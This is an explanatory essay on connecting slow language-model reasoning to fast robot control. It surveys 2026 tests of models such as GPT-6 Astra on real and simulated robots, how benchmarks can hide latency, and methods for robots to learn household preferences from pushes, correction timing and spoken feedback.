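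The models did better when they wrote programs. Three Claude models wrote controllers that kept the four-legged robot balanced for nearly two seconds, about the length of the test. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 wrote similarly strong controllers, although both were much worse at driving the motors directly. Writing a program is another way to connect slow reasoning to fast control, because the model reasons before the robot moves. But only a few models balanced the robot solidly on the first attempt, and the researchers reset it after each failure. A model writing a program to carry a pan would need to practise in a simulator or with an empty pan.

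The models could also train their own policies, with up to four hours to do so. GPT-5.4 and Mythos Preview did this best. On the simple machines, though, nearly all the models got better results by writing a program.

High-level commands worked better still. When a trained walking policy handled the legs, the models only had to choose speeds and turns from a camera image. They could complete simple navigation tasks, and the best run averaged 54 out of 100 over eleven tasks. They often lost track of where the robot was. Telling them its compass heading helped every model tested, more than most extra pictures did. Similarly, Mythos Preview's success on ten of the kitchen tasks rose from 6% to 32% when the arm's operator could place a cursor on an image to identify an object and its distance.

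In one task, models had no camera and had to give the whole sequence of commands in advance from a map of an L-shaped hallway, which is like executing one very long action chunk. Mythos Preview did well after a single practice run, but on a longer course neither it nor Opus 4.7 ever succeeded, even after 20 practice runs.

The trials with the real robot were informal, but they show why a slow layer needs a fast one beneath it. One model saw a small bin ahead, wrongly located it to the left and out of the way, and walked the robot into it. The robot caught a leg on the bin and dragged it for a couple of metres before the researchers stopped the robot. Another model, Grok 4.1 Fast, headed for a table it had seen reflected in a glass door. A reflex that stopped the robot when its leg met unexpected resistance would have kept it from dragging the bin, without any reasoning.

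### When supervision makes things worse

Berman and colleagues also let the models supervise MolmoAct, a trained policy for the arm. At each step MolmoAct proposed a movement, and the language model could accept, change or replace it.

Supervising MolmoAct raised the models' success rates far above what they achieved through direct control. But on the 40 standard tasks, every model did worse than MolmoAct did without supervision, because the models kept overriding movements that would have worked. Mythos Preview did worse than the older Opus 4.5 and 4.6 for this reason. The best supervisors kept most of MolmoAct's success rate, while the early ones lost most of it.

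The researchers then made three new tasks that MolmoAct had failed in every trial. Several models had some success on these tasks, and Mythos Preview completed a sizeable share. Each model had only 36 trials, so the exact rankings are uncertain.

A little arithmetic explains why the same supervisor can be harmful on one task and useful on another. Let $p$ be the chance that the policy's next movement is wrong, $c$ the chance that the supervisor corrects a wrong movement, and $f$ the chance that it spoils a right one. Supervision helps when

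$$pc > (1-p)f$$

If the policy is wrong 5% of the time, the supervisor reduces total errors only if it corrects wrong movements at more than 19 times the rate at which it spoils right ones. A supervisor that spoils 3% of right movements would need to correct over 57% of wrong ones. If the policy is always wrong, there are no right movements to spoil, so any correction is a gain.

A good supervisor should interfere less when the policy is competent. The newer Claude models did this, following MolmoAct closely on the standard tasks and much less on the new ones. Opus 4 and 4.1 followed it about equally often on both, which suggests that they weren't judging its movements.

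### Deciding which layer wins

Designers disagreed about how to connect slow reasoning to fast control long before language models. In Brooks's robots, a higher layer replaced the output of a lower one. Gat contrasts this with two later robots, Tooth and Rocky III, whose higher layers supplied goals or advice while the lower layers worked out the movements. Both ran dozens of trials without failing. Herbert, a can-collecting robot built by Brooks's group, was very unreliable, though its task was harder. Gat also quotes Hartley, an engineer who had tried Brooks's method and concluded that the low level should sometimes override the high one.

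Delay affects general advice less than detailed commands. If the slow layer sends an instruction to move the pan to the table, the fast layer can still steer around a child who wasn't there when the instruction was sent, whereas a command to move 5 centimetres forward may be wrong by the time it arrives. The supervisors in Berman and colleagues' work could edit individual movements partly because nothing in the simulated kitchens moved unless the arm moved it.

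In the kitchen, a slow layer with too much authority could undo a reflex. Suppose it starts a 2.5-second computation while the doorway is empty. Two seconds later, the child steps out and the reflex begins to brake. Half a second after that, the slow layer finishes its computation and decides to continue to the table. If that decision overrides the reflex, the robot will speed up towards the child.

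The robot can prevent this by letting the slow layer cancel a reflex only if the decision is based on an image taken after the reflex was triggered. If the slow layer always finishes one computation before starting the next, the robot could wait up to 5 seconds for such a decision. If the reflex interrupts the slow layer and makes it start again, the wait is 2.5 seconds. The slow layer can still slow the robot gently at any time, even based on an old image, because an unnecessary gentle stop does little harm. Safety filters, covered later, can apply such limits to every command.

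The designer also has to decide what happens when the slow layer doesn't respond. *ROSA* (Jiang, Clemons and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which many factory robots share powerful computers over a network. For each task, an engineer sets a deadline for every model and specifies what the robot should do if a model misses it, such as stop, try again or call a person. The robots keep low-level control and emergency stopping on board, where a network fault can't delay them.

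The simplest test for a bad division of authority is to run the fast layer alone on tasks it can already do. If it does better alone, the slow layer is interfering too much. A tester can also compare how often the slow layer overrides the fast one on tasks the fast layer can do and on tasks it can't. If the rates are about the same, the slow layer probably can't detect when it is needed.

It also helps to add 100 or 200 milliseconds of delay, as Black and colleagues did, because a robot that starts to shake or hesitate under this delay may do the same at home when its network is busy. The tester should also check what happens after a reflex fires. If the robot brakes, sets off and brakes again while the child is still standing there, the slow layer is cancelling the reflex too early, and each new start may spill oil from the pan.

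## Testing whether the reasoning model needs a body of its own

A general language model in the slow layer has learned most of what it knows from text and images. The strongest version of the body claim is that competence in the physical world can only be learned by acting through a body. If this is right, a model that knows pans only from text and images will handle them badly however fast its computer is, and designers should use something else for the slow layer.

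### What people expected in 2022

The 2022 essay mentioned earlier, which called embodiment indispensable for artificial general intelligence, proposed a way to test the opposing view. A model trained only on images and text would have to work out the motor settings for a robot it had never used, and operate that robot at least as well as a person with a remote control.

The essay predicted that this would fail. People who learn to surf rely on knowing how agile they are, but a model that learns only from recordings of others never finds out what would have happened if it had moved differently. According to the essay, such a model wouldn't learn to correct its own mistakes and couldn't estimate motor settings well enough for precise control.

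These expectations fitted the robots of the time. Williams (2026) recounts in *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* that in 2022 Google's SayCan system used a language model to split jobs such as cleaning up a spill into steps, but other software had to produce the movements. A year later, Google trained a model on 130,000 robot demonstrations so that it could produce movements itself. The largest version managed one to three commands a second.

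In September 2026 Phillip Isola argued in *Robot-Use Agents* that a language model can use a robot as a tool, much as it uses a calculator or a web browser. Researchers had objected that language models were too slow, had poor spatial intelligence and didn't understand causes well enough. Isola thinks newer models are overcoming these limits, though dedicated robot systems still perform far better. The model would run in a data centre and might control a car as easily as a factory arm, so bodies would be interchangeable. If the strong body claim is right, skill learned through one body shouldn't transfer so easily to another.

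### What happened when language models got robots

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose model, on 3 September 2026, and several groups soon connected it to robots. Cai, Wu, Tao and colleagues (2026) tested the model on eight real robots, from single arms to a humanoid, in *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?*, a study led by the Chinese company SenseTime. The model received no demonstrations or training for any of these robots. People gave it written information such as joint limits and camera positions, and for some robots they also suggested where to grip. Each trial normally lasted up to an hour, with a person holding an emergency stop.

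| Task | Successes |
|---|---|
| Picking up and placing rigid objects | 17 of 18 |
| Turning, walking and stopping a humanoid | 3 of 3 |
| Folding cloth with one type of arm | 2 of 4 |
| Finding things in a room with a wheeled robot | 9 of 23 |
| Inserting a plug | 0 of 11 |

With only 11 attempts, the true success rate for plugs could be as high as about one in four. The result for rigid objects is already hard to reconcile with the 2022 prediction.

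A trial in which a robot had to put a flower in a vase is more telling. A robot with one arm held the stem from above, so its wrist camera couldn't see the mouth of the vase, and it dropped the flower beside the vase. On a robot with two arms, the model moved the free arm until that arm's camera could see the mouth, and then put the flower in. It did this without an example to copy, since people who record demonstrations usually watch the scene with their own eyes and rarely move a robot's camera to get a better view.

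The model could also correct its mistakes. On RoboDojo, a set of simulated tasks, Cai and colleagues let it study demonstrations beforehand and write notes for itself. They then allowed it ten times the usual number of movements. Its success rate roughly tripled, to 81.9%, because it detected failed actions and tried something else.

The robotics company XDOF runs a test called Ember-0, in which real two-armed robots without touch sensors attempt 16 tasks, 30 times each. GPT-6 Astra succeeded 19.6% of the time, and GPT-6.2 Astra reached 41.2% two months later, according to 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026). The newer model managed to spread out a T-shirt, which earlier models had failed to do in 143 attempts. The success rate for picking up bread with tongs rose from 10% to 90%.

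In October, Artificial Analysis tested models on a physical arm, and in November it tested them on the simulated humanoid described earlier. Every model walked it to its goal in every navigation trial without moving a package. GPT-6.2 Astra also succeeded every time at playing a melody on a toy piano, adding on an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart delivered by conveyor. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 came second overall, succeeding in 43 of its 100 trials.

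A reasoning model seems to control a robot better when it can see the scene while choosing movements. *Modern LLMs as robot control policies* (Toropov, 2026) reports tests of GPT-6 Astra on a two-armed robot, done for the data company Toloka. When the model used camera images to control the movements, it succeeded 90% of the time on a hard object-selection test, compared with 30% for conventional control software. When it could only choose ready-made movements from written descriptions, it succeeded 25% of the time on an easier version of the test.

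### An hour of thinking for a minute of movement

The models were slow. RoboDojo's standard limits allow between 8 and 76 seconds of movement, but GPT-6 Astra spent an average of 55 minutes computing, at least 40 times as long as the robot could move. On the real humanoid, it spent about 90% of each run computing, and a single trial of picking something up took over an hour.

数智前线's *Astra冲击波与具身行业的50天* (2026) reports that putting a pen in a pen holder, which takes a person a few seconds, took four hours and cost $55. It also compares the model with a BMW production line, where a robot has 37 seconds to load each part. The model takes 18.56 seconds per decision, so two decisions would take just over 37 seconds, and it could finish only one before the next part was due.

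Simple jobs can be inexpensive. Cai and colleagues estimate that a million tokens cost about a dollar, and one set of simulated tabletop tasks used about that many per attempt. But each attempt took nearly an hour, so the wait might bother the owner of a household robot more than the cost.

Failures make harder jobs much more expensive, since

$$\text{cost per completed task} = \frac{\text{cost per attempt}}{\text{success rate}}$$

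Playground reports that on the hardest tasks in a test with real robots, the best language model finished one in ten, at about 30 minutes and $115 per completed task. Each attempt must therefore have taken about 3 minutes and cost about $12. At $20 an hour, $115 would pay for nearly six hours of a person's work.

Playground also calculates that if progress since September continued for another year, the model would complete nine in ten of these tasks, at about $12 and 3 minutes each. This is a long extrapolation from a three-month trend. The savings in money and time would come entirely from fewer failures, so the model's reasoning would be no faster and it would still be too slow to react when a child steps out.

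### Finding out what the robot lacked

When a robot fails, its designer can change one thing and run the task again.

| Change | If the robot now succeeds, it lacked |
|---|---|
| Pause the world while the model thinks | Time |
| Add a touch sensor or another camera | A sense |
| Give the model the missing fact in writing | Knowledge that text can supply |
| Let the model practise with the robot | Experience of acting |

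Success after practice supports the claim that the model needs a body of its own, but only if written advice didn't work. Otherwise, practice may have taught the model something it could have learned from written advice.

Simple written guidance fixed several failures. 新智元's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4* describes a model that recognised a pot in a simulation called RoboColiseum but gripped it awkwardly. When someone told it to hold the handles, it lifted the pot steadily with both hands. On one of Cai and colleagues' real robots, the model failed all three attempts to grasp with a pair of robotic hands. It succeeded in all three after a person wrote out grasping movements for it.

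Tasks that need touch were harder. GPT-6 Astra put a block in a bowl in 19 of 20 attempts, but fitted a round puzzle piece into its slot in only 2 of 20, according to 机器之心's *机器人领域的OpenAI，竟然是OpenAI自己？* (2026). A camera can show that the piece is above the slot, but once the piece jams, the robot needs to feel which edge is caught. In another of Cai and colleagues' trials, finger joints stalled during repeated grasps and reached 62 °C. The model had no direct measure of the load on them, only a temperature limit it had set itself. A person with numb fingers would also struggle with these tasks, even after a lifetime in a body.

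The failures that look most like a lack of bodily experience happened in a simulated flat that Cai and colleagues built. In one task, a model controlling a robot had to get bacon out of a fridge. The robot held the door open with one arm but stood where the door blocked its other arm. When it let go of the handle to reach in, the door swung shut. While tidying a desk, the same model moved a book successfully but pushed the monitor out of place with the robot's elbow, because it had planned where the gripper should go but not where the rest of the robot would be.

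Most people learn to stand clear of a fridge door without being told, and few would think to write it down. This makes it a good case for the claim that the reasoning model needs its own body, though far from a conclusive one. Cai and colleagues point out that in the older benchmarks, demonstrations showed the model where to stand. If a recording of another robot is enough, the model doesn't need to have opened the fridge itself. A good next trial would compare a model that has practised with one that has only read "stand beside the door, on the side away from the hinge".

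### The egg that burned while the model was right

In the simulated flat, time kept passing while GPT-6 Astra reasoned. The model was watching through the head camera of a robot that was frying an egg. It correctly decided to turn off the burner once the egg had set. That decision took 8 seconds, but the burner stayed on for about 90 seconds after the egg had set, and by then the egg had charred.

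The model might have succeeded if it had known how slow it was, but more knowledge about eggs wouldn't have helped. Eggs set fairly predictably, so a model that expected to need 90 seconds could have begun turning off the burner 90 seconds early, and its designer could have put that figure in its instructions. But a child can step into the robot's path without warning, and in that case the robot needs a faster response.

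This run shows why a high score in a simulator that pauses while the model computes may mean little in a kitchen. On RoboDojo, an egg would have spent at most about a minute on the hob while the model computed for nearly an hour. One simulated run can't show how often such a model would burn an egg.

### How a test can hide slowness

Using a real robot doesn't make speed matter if nothing else in the room changes. A block beside a bowl will still be there however long the robot takes to move it. In Artificial Analysis's piano task, the robot succeeds if the last keys it presses match the melody, so a performance with ten seconds between notes counts the same as one played in time.

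In some tests, mistakes also have few consequences. Giving the robot ten times as many movements helped in simulation because it could keep trying. On the real robots, pressing too hard often triggered a protective stop that ended the trial, and an overheated joint ended both attempts at collecting flowers. If a real robot spills oil on its first attempt, it has less oil in the pan for the second.

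Checking only the end result can also miss mistakes. In the simulated flat, the robot opened the fridge to put milk away, then carried fruit to the table and left the door open for nearly eight minutes. It had closed the door by the end, so a check of the final scene would have shown nothing wrong. BEHAVIOR, an established household benchmark, counts bacon as cooked once it has reached a certain temperature, so burned bacon passes. The bacon task also doesn't require the robot to turn off the stove.

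### Building a test with a running clock

In a simulator, a tester can choose how fast the world runs while the model thinks. Let $\lambda$ be that speed as a fraction of normal. Then

$$T_{\text{world}} = T_{\text{moving}} + \lambda\,T_{\text{thinking}}$$

With $\lambda = 0$ the environment pauses while the robot thinks, and with $\lambda = 1$ it keeps running, as a real kitchen would. Suppose the robot needs 60 seconds of thinking and 30 seconds of movement to turn off the burner after the egg sets. It turns the burner off 30 seconds late at $\lambda = 0$, 60 seconds late at $\lambda = 0.5$ and 90 seconds late at $\lambda = 1$.

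The tester runs the same tasks at several settings of $\lambda$. A robot that fails equally often at all of them has a problem with knowledge or touch, and faster chips won't help. If it succeeds at $\lambda = 0$ but fails as the clock speeds up, the problem is timing. The designer can then use the setting at which it starts to fail to work out how much faster it needs to be. A robot that succeeds only up to $\lambda = 0.1$ needs a model that runs ten times faster, or a fast layer that handles the urgent part of the task.

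Cai and colleagues propose further rules for such a test. While the model thinks, the robot continues with its previous command, as a real one would. The time the computer spends drawing the scene doesn't count. The judge keeps watching for a few minutes after the robot says it has finished, and checks duties that weren't in the request. In their breakfast example, the robot must close the fridge within a minute of opening it and turn off an empty burner within two.

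The score in that example also depends on when breakfast arrives. Toast earns 0.5, egg and toast 0.8, and egg, toast and coffee 1.0. Breakfast keeps its full value until the resident has to leave at 15 minutes, then loses value steadily until it is worthless at 30. If the tester multiplies the meal's score by the fraction of its value left, egg and toast after 12 minutes scores 0.8. The full breakfast after 24 minutes scores 0.4, so a robot can score lower even though it made a better meal.

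A running clock makes results harder to repeat, because a model in a data centre answers more slowly when many people are using it. Some tests instead advance the clock by a fixed amount for each token the model produces. Their results are repeatable, but the simulated delays don't match those a household would experience. A tester could record the delays of the real service over a week, including the worst ones, and replay them in the simulator.

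The final test for the pan of oil has to use the real robot. The tester can fill the pan with cold coloured water and pull a padded, child-sized dummy across the robot's path at 1 m/s, at moments the robot can't predict. Some runs should have no dummy, since otherwise a robot could pass by stopping at every doorway. If the robot stops in time in 60 runs out of 60, its true failure rate could still be about 5%. Showing that the rate is below 1% takes about 300 runs without a failure.

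### What defenders of the body claim can reply

One reply is that the new models may have learned from robots after all. Playground compared 21 language models and found that the better ones at coding were usually better at controlling robots. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 382 points more than its coding results predicted, which makes its odds of outscoring another system about nine times what they would be at the predicted score. Playground believes that AI companies are tuning their models for robot use, though it can't identify the cause from public results.

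If GPT-6.2 Astra was trained on robot data, the tests no longer meet the conditions of the 2022 essay, which counted a model trained on robot data as embodied and one trained on recordings of people as not. The essay acknowledged that this line was subjective. How the model used the data also matters. Studying recordings of other robots isn't acting through a body, but training by trial and error in a robot simulator comes close. Without knowing which of these happened, nobody can use GPT-6.2 Astra as clean evidence that a model without any robot experience can do what the tests require.

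Defenders can also say that the models rely on human bodily experience. People wrote the training text, and they knew from experience that pans are hot and wet floors are slippery. This is surely true, but it changes the claim from the model needing its own body to somebody having had one, a condition every language model already meets. The reply is still useful for its prediction that models will be weakest on things people rarely write down, such as how hard to push a plug or where to stand when opening a fridge. The autumn trials fit that prediction fairly well.

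The strongest reply is that systems trained on robot data still do better at some physical jobs. In RoboColiseum, four leading language models beat specialised policies at following instructions and understanding space, according to 新智元. But a specialised policy called Paimon beat all four at jobs such as opening doors, pouring and stocking shelves. When GPT-6 Astra tried to control a walking four-legged robot directly at 50 commands a second, it lasted five seconds because it couldn't compute fast enough, 机器之心 reports. Slowness may not explain Paimon's lead, however.

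A comparison by Cai and colleagues comes closer to isolating the effect of bodily experience, because the simulator paused, so slowness didn't count. They used π0.5, a vision-language-action model trained on robot demonstrations, including some for the RoboDojo tasks.

| What controlled the robot | Success on RoboDojo |
|---|---|
| π0.5 alone | 6.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra alone | 15.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra with notes from demonstrations | 29.7% |
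| GPT-6 Astra with those notes, reviewing π0.5's proposed movements | 54.2% |

The model with no training for these tasks did better than the one trained on them. The two differ in much more than their experience with robots, so this result doesn't show that such experience is useless. Adding π0.5 to GPT-6 Astra and its notes nearly doubled the success rate. Supervision helped here, unlike on the standard tasks in Anthropic's *Claude plays robotics*, probably because π0.5 was usually wrong and supervision had few good movements to disrupt.

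### The part of the claim that survives

The strongest form of the claim that a reasoning model needs its own body is probably false. A model that learned mainly from text and images can choose sensible movements for many different robots, detect when those movements fail and try something else. If robot data turns out to explain much of this ability, the claim will need reconsidering, but the model would still not need a body that it kept and learned through.

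A weaker form of the requirement still holds for the whole agent, though not for its reasoning model. Some part of the agent has to fit the particular body. It needs information about how far the elbow sticks out, how much the fingers can carry and how the wheels respond, and for contact it needs sensors and a controller fast enough to use them. Much of that information can come from documents. On one wheeled robot, GPT-6 Astra wrote its own description of the machine by reading the manufacturer's documentation and querying the sensors and controllers, without moving the robot. Controllers for balance and grip, however, usually need training or tuning on the robot or in a good simulation of it.

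That controller should also run on the robot itself. Zeyu Shen, a robotics researcher whom Williams interviewed, points out that Astra is far too large to run there, so a robot would probably need a small local model in case its internet connection fails. If the connection fails while the household robot is carrying the oil, the local controller must be able to keep the pan level, stop for the child and put the pan down safely without the language model.

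## Learning what people want while acting among them

A robot that can stop for a child and put a pan down safely still has to learn how a particular family wants things done. The parents may want hot pans kept low over the counter or away from the laptop. The robot gets much of its evidence about these preferences while it is moving, when someone pushes its arm, shouts "no" or jumps out of the way. Neither the person choosing the signal nor the robot interpreting it has much time.

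### A push as evidence

Robots that work near people usually treat a push as a disturbance. Under impedance control, the arm gives way like a spring, then returns to its planned path when the person lets go. If the robot is carrying a pan too high, the person has to keep holding it down.

In 2017, Bajcsy, O'Malley and colleagues, in *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction*, proposed that the robot should treat the push as information about what the person wants. They model the person as having a reward in mind:

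$$r = \theta \cdot \phi(x) - \lambda \lVert u_H \rVert^2$$

Here $\phi(x)$ is a list of features of the robot's state $x$, such as the height of the pan, and $\theta$ is the weight the person gives each one. The last term is the effort of pushing with force $u_H$, which people would rather avoid. The robot knows the features but not the weights. It assumes that people push in roughly the way that is best under their own weights.

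Ideally, the robot would work out how likely every possible set of weights is after each push, but that takes too long while someone is holding its arm. Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Interaction as Communication*, a longer account of the method, point out that recent solvers couldn't find exact solutions to even a toy problem of this kind within a second. Their robot therefore keeps only a single best guess $\hat\theta$. It also converts each push into a path that the person might have intended, by bending its planned path in the direction of the push while keeping the two ends fixed. It then compares the feature totals $\Phi$ of the intended path $\xi_H$ and its own path $\xi_R$:

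$$\hat\theta_{\text{new}} = \hat\theta_{\text{old}} + \alpha\,\bigl(\Phi(\xi_H) - \Phi(\xi_R)\bigr)$$

The learning rate $\alpha$ sets how much one push can change.

Suppose the robot is moving the pan along a counter at a height of 0.6 metres, and a parent pushes it lower because oil splashes further when it falls from higher up. The bent path has an average height of 0.5 metres. If the feature is average height, its weight starts at 0 and $\alpha$ is 2, the new weight is

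$$0 + 2 \times (0.5 - 0.6) = -0.2$$

so height now counts against a path. Suppose also that the robot picks the height $h$ that maximizes $\theta h - (h - 0.6)^2$, where the second term is its original reason for staying at 0.6 metres. The best height is $0.6 + \theta/2$, which is now 0.5 metres. The robot carries the pan 10 centimetres lower for the rest of the trip, and over the next counter too, without another push.

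Bajcsy and colleagues tested this with ten people and a robot arm that carried a cup at a tilt, too high above a table, or over a laptop. People pushed the learning robot with less force and for less time than the robot using impedance control, and the cup stayed closer to the right path. On a seven-point scale, they rated the learning robot 5.1 for understanding what they wanted and the impedance-controlled robot 1.7. But they didn't find the learning robot more predictable. One said that after a hard push it sometimes seemed to "fall into another mode".

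The study shows that people can communicate a goal to a robot by pushing it, but discovering what people value is harder. The researchers chose the goal, showed it to the participants and told the robot which features mattered, but a household robot wouldn't have that help.

### Learning the wrong lesson from a push

People rarely change only one thing when they push. If the parent's push also tilts the pan, the robot may learn that keeping the pan level matters less. For example, if levelness has a weight of 1.0 and the push reduces the levelness feature by 0.04, the weight falls to 0.92 at the same learning rate. To prevent this, Losey and colleagues update only the weight of the feature that the push changed most, with all the features on comparable scales. Here that feature is height, so the weight on levelness stays at 1.0.

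In a simulation with a clumsy person, this remedy cut the average number of moments when the person had to correct the robot from 5.24 to 3.56. Results were mixed in a study with 12 people. The remedy helped when both the angle and height of a cup were wrong. When only the height was wrong, the robot was better at preserving the angle but worse at learning the height.

A push can also have a reason that the robot cannot represent. The parent may push the pan away from the edge because the child can reach it there, but a robot with no feature for a child's reach will interpret the push as a preference about height or tilt. *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) showed that tracking uncertainty doesn't solve this, because the robot compares its available explanations without checking whether any of them is right. Later work by the same group gives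 less weight to pushes that the robot's features explain badly.

The update rule also works the same way no matter who moves the arm. If the child pulls the arm down to see what is in the pan, the robot will learn to carry hot oil lower. A household robot needs to recognise who touched it and shouldn't let a child's pull weaken a safety preference.

### When people step in

When someone intervenes is also evidence of what they want. In *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing*, Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald (2026) studied 3,585 corrections by 120 people who supervised a robot arm as it put shapes into holes. Earlier work often assumed that people become more likely to intervene as the robot's path becomes less efficient. A model that also used features such as the movement's direction and smoothness predicted the participants' corrections better.

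While the person was still moving the arm, timing helped the robot infer where they were trying to move it, except when the analysis included corrections at the very end of a movement. Once the person let go, timing added nothing because the gripper was usually already close to the goal.

Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, used 876 of these corrections. Their method took each one to mean that the person preferred the new path to the planned one, without assuming the new path was ideal. It also assumed that the person's approval was falling in the moments before they stepped in, which helped it predict how soon a correction would come, with an average error of about a second. That is too imprecise for emergencies, but a robot might use the prediction to slow down when someone seems about to intervene. So far, the method has been tried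 only on recorded data.

*When, Where, and What to Correct* (2026) relies even less on people's corrections. It uses them to choose which kinds of adjustment a robot should try, and the robot then finds the best adjustment through trial and reward. This suits tasks where people know roughly what is wrong but can't demonstrate the right movement well. It is less suited to carrying oil near a child, because a robot can't safely learn that by trial and error at home.

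### A "no" that arrives late

A shout is easier to give than a push, but it contains less information because it doesn't specify a better path. The robot may also be doing something else by the time it hears the shout.

*Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009) describes a method called TAMER, in which a person watches an agent and presses one key for approval and another for disapproval. The agent learns to predict how much the person will approve of each action, then picks the action with the highest prediction. Unlike most reinforcement learning agents, it doesn't add up future rewards, because Knox and Stone assume the person has already considered the consequences.

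In the game Tetris, people had time to judge each action. Nine people trained agents that cleared an average of about 66 lines in their third game. In Mountain Car, a simulated car had to rock back and forth to get up a hill, and it chose an action about every 0.15 seconds. Nobody can judge actions individually at that speed, so TAMER spreads each piece of feedback over several recent actions. If $f(x)$ is the probability density of a delay of $x$ seconds between an action and the feedback, an action that lasted from $t_2$ to $t_1$ seconds ago gets a share of

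$$c = \int_{t_1}^{t_2} f(x)\,dx$$

Knox and Stone assume that nobody responds in under 0.2 seconds. For Mountain Car, they spread the feedback evenly over the period from 0.2 to 0.6 seconds before it was given. They also give the example of a gamma distribution with shape 2 and scale 0.28 seconds, which rises quickly and then tails off.

Now suppose that the household robot lifts the pan, swings it out past the edge of the counter and then pulls it back. The parent objects to the swing, but says "no" just as the robot finishes pulling back. If the gamma curve starts at 0.2 seconds, the shares are:

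| What the robot did | Time before the "no" | Share of the blame |
|---|---|---|
| Lifted the pan | 1.5 to 1.0 s | 17% |
| Swung it past the edge | 1.0 to 0.5 s | 49% |
| Pulled it back | 0.5 to 0 s | 29% |

Earlier movements get the other 5%. A learner that ignored the delay would put all the blame on pulling back, even though pulling back was the right thing to do.

Spreading the blame reduces this mistake but doesn't eliminate it. Suppose each movement's predicted approval starts at zero, a "no" counts as −1 and the learning rate is 0.5. The prediction then falls to −0.24 for the swing and −0.15 for pulling back. If the pan is past the edge again and the prediction for holding still is zero, the robot will hold still and leave the pan there. Silence won't correct this, because TAMER learns nothing when the person gives no feedback, since they may have stopped paying attention. The parent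 has to say "good" when the robot pulls the pan back.

The robot's latency can make the mistake worse. If its software takes half a second to recognise the word and the robot counts back from the moment of recognition, it assigns 49% of the blame to pulling back and only 17% to the swing. The robot should therefore count back from when the parent began to speak.

A delay curve won't help if the parent complains at dinner about something that happened an hour earlier. The slow layer would have to match the complaint to a stored record of the event.

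### When a hurried action isn't a choice

Bajcsy and colleagues assume that people push a robot in ways that roughly serve their goals. This is reasonable when someone calmly lowers a cup, but less so when someone panics. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues, 2025) reviews 172 papers and defines value alignment as a continuing process that must manage the cognitive limits of both people and machines. Lack of time is one of the tightest of these limits in an emergency.

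In 2016 Owain Evans, Andreas Stuhlmüller and Noah Goodman proposed a way to infer the preferences of people who have false beliefs or give in to temptation. Their method starts with a model of how such a person plans, then works backwards from the person's actions to the preferences that best explain them. For example, someone who walks to a café, finds it closed and eats at a restaurant instead may still prefer the café. A learner that assumed they knew the opening hours would conclude that they preferred the restaurant.

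The same approach works for people who have too little time. Suppose the child steps out and the parent shoves the robot's arm to the left, so that the oil lands on a laptop. A shove to the right would have landed the oil on the bare floor. Before the shove, the robot was 90% sure that the parent cared about the laptop.

Assume that a parent who cares about the laptop and has time to think would shove left only 5% of the time, while one who doesn't care would shove left half the time. If the robot treats the shove as a considered choice, Bayes' rule gives

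$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.05}{0.9 \times 0.05 + 0.1 \times 0.5} \approx 0.47$$

After one panicked shove, the robot is no longer confident that the parent cares about the laptop.

A better model allows for haste. Let $q$ be the probability that the parent had no time to compare the options. Then the chance of an action $a$ from someone with values $v$ is

$$P(a \mid v) = (1-q)\,P_{\text{considered}}(a \mid v) + q\,P_{\text{hurried}}(a)$$

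If $q$ is 0.9 and hurried people shove left half the time, a parent who cares about the laptop would shove left with probability $0.1 \times 0.05 + 0.9 \times 0.5 = 0.455$. The robot's confidence that the parent cares about the laptop then falls only from 90% to 89%. Missing knowledge has a similar effect. If the robot's body hid the laptop from the parent, the shove is almost no evidence of how much the parent values it.

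However, a robot could use haste to explain away any behaviour it didn't expect. The same shove could come from a careful parent who had no time or a careless one who had plenty, so the robot needs other evidence to estimate $q$. It can measure how long the child was visible before the parent moved and compare that with typical human reaction times. It should also learn mostly from calm behaviour, such as where the parent puts hot pans when nobody is in the way.

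### Interests that nobody states

The psychologist Geoffrey Miller argued in 2022 that AI systems should be aligned with the interests of people's bodies as well as with what people say and choose. A flinch, for example, protects the body without a considered choice. Bodies also regulate temperature, blood sugar and much else without their owners noticing, so people can't state all of their bodies' interests. In one of Miller's examples, a martial artist tells a robot sparring partner to attack as hard as it can. The robot needs to know how much pressure her elbow can take, but she may be unable to tell it.

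A household robot faces the same problem with a small child, who can't explain how hot a plate can safely be. A robot that learned by watching adults pick up warm plates would overestimate the safe temperature, because a child's thinner skin burns more easily.

One objection is that these are facts about how to protect people, not additional values. If the robot knows that the parents want their child unharmed, it can look up safe temperatures in medical research. Treating every bodily process as a value could also lead a robot to overrule people. Someone with a terminal illness may refuse treatment that would keep their body alive, and Miller accepts that a person's stated wishes should sometimes prevail in such cases.

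The objection seems right about what a value is, but much of Miller's practical advice doesn't depend on that. People's choices are a poor guide to how much force or heat a body can withstand, so designers should take those limits from evidence about injuries.

### What to record, and when to ask

A robot can reinterpret a correction later only if it has recorded the circumstances. A designer should have it store at least the following:

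| Record | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| The planned path and the corrected path | The robot learns from the difference between them |
| The movement the robot actually made | Its controller may have limited the movement it was told to make |
| When the person spoke or touched the arm, and when the software noticed | Otherwise the wrong movement may get the blame |
| Who intervened | A child's pull shouldn't count like a parent's push |
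| What the person could see, and for how long | They may have been hurried or unaware of something |
| Trips on which nobody intervened | The robot needs them to learn what people accept |

Even the last row needs careful interpretation, because whether someone steps in depends partly on what they expect of the robot. Wang and colleagues report from an earlier study that people tend to intervene sooner, and sometimes unnecessarily, when a robot seems more competent.

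When the record leaves a correction ambiguous, the robot can ask. Let $p$ be the probability that its best explanation is wrong, $L$ the harm from acting on a wrong explanation and $c$ the cost of interrupting someone. A question is worthwhile if

$$pL > c$$

and if the answer will arrive before the robot has to act. Suppose the robot is 70% sure that the parent wanted the pan lower and thinks they may instead have wanted it away from the edge. If a mistake would be ten times as bad as an interruption, then $pL$ is three times $c$, and the robot should ask. At 95% it should carry on. A robot that keeps only a single best guess, as Bajcsy and colleagues' does, can't make this calculation, so it needs to keep at least a few rival explanations.

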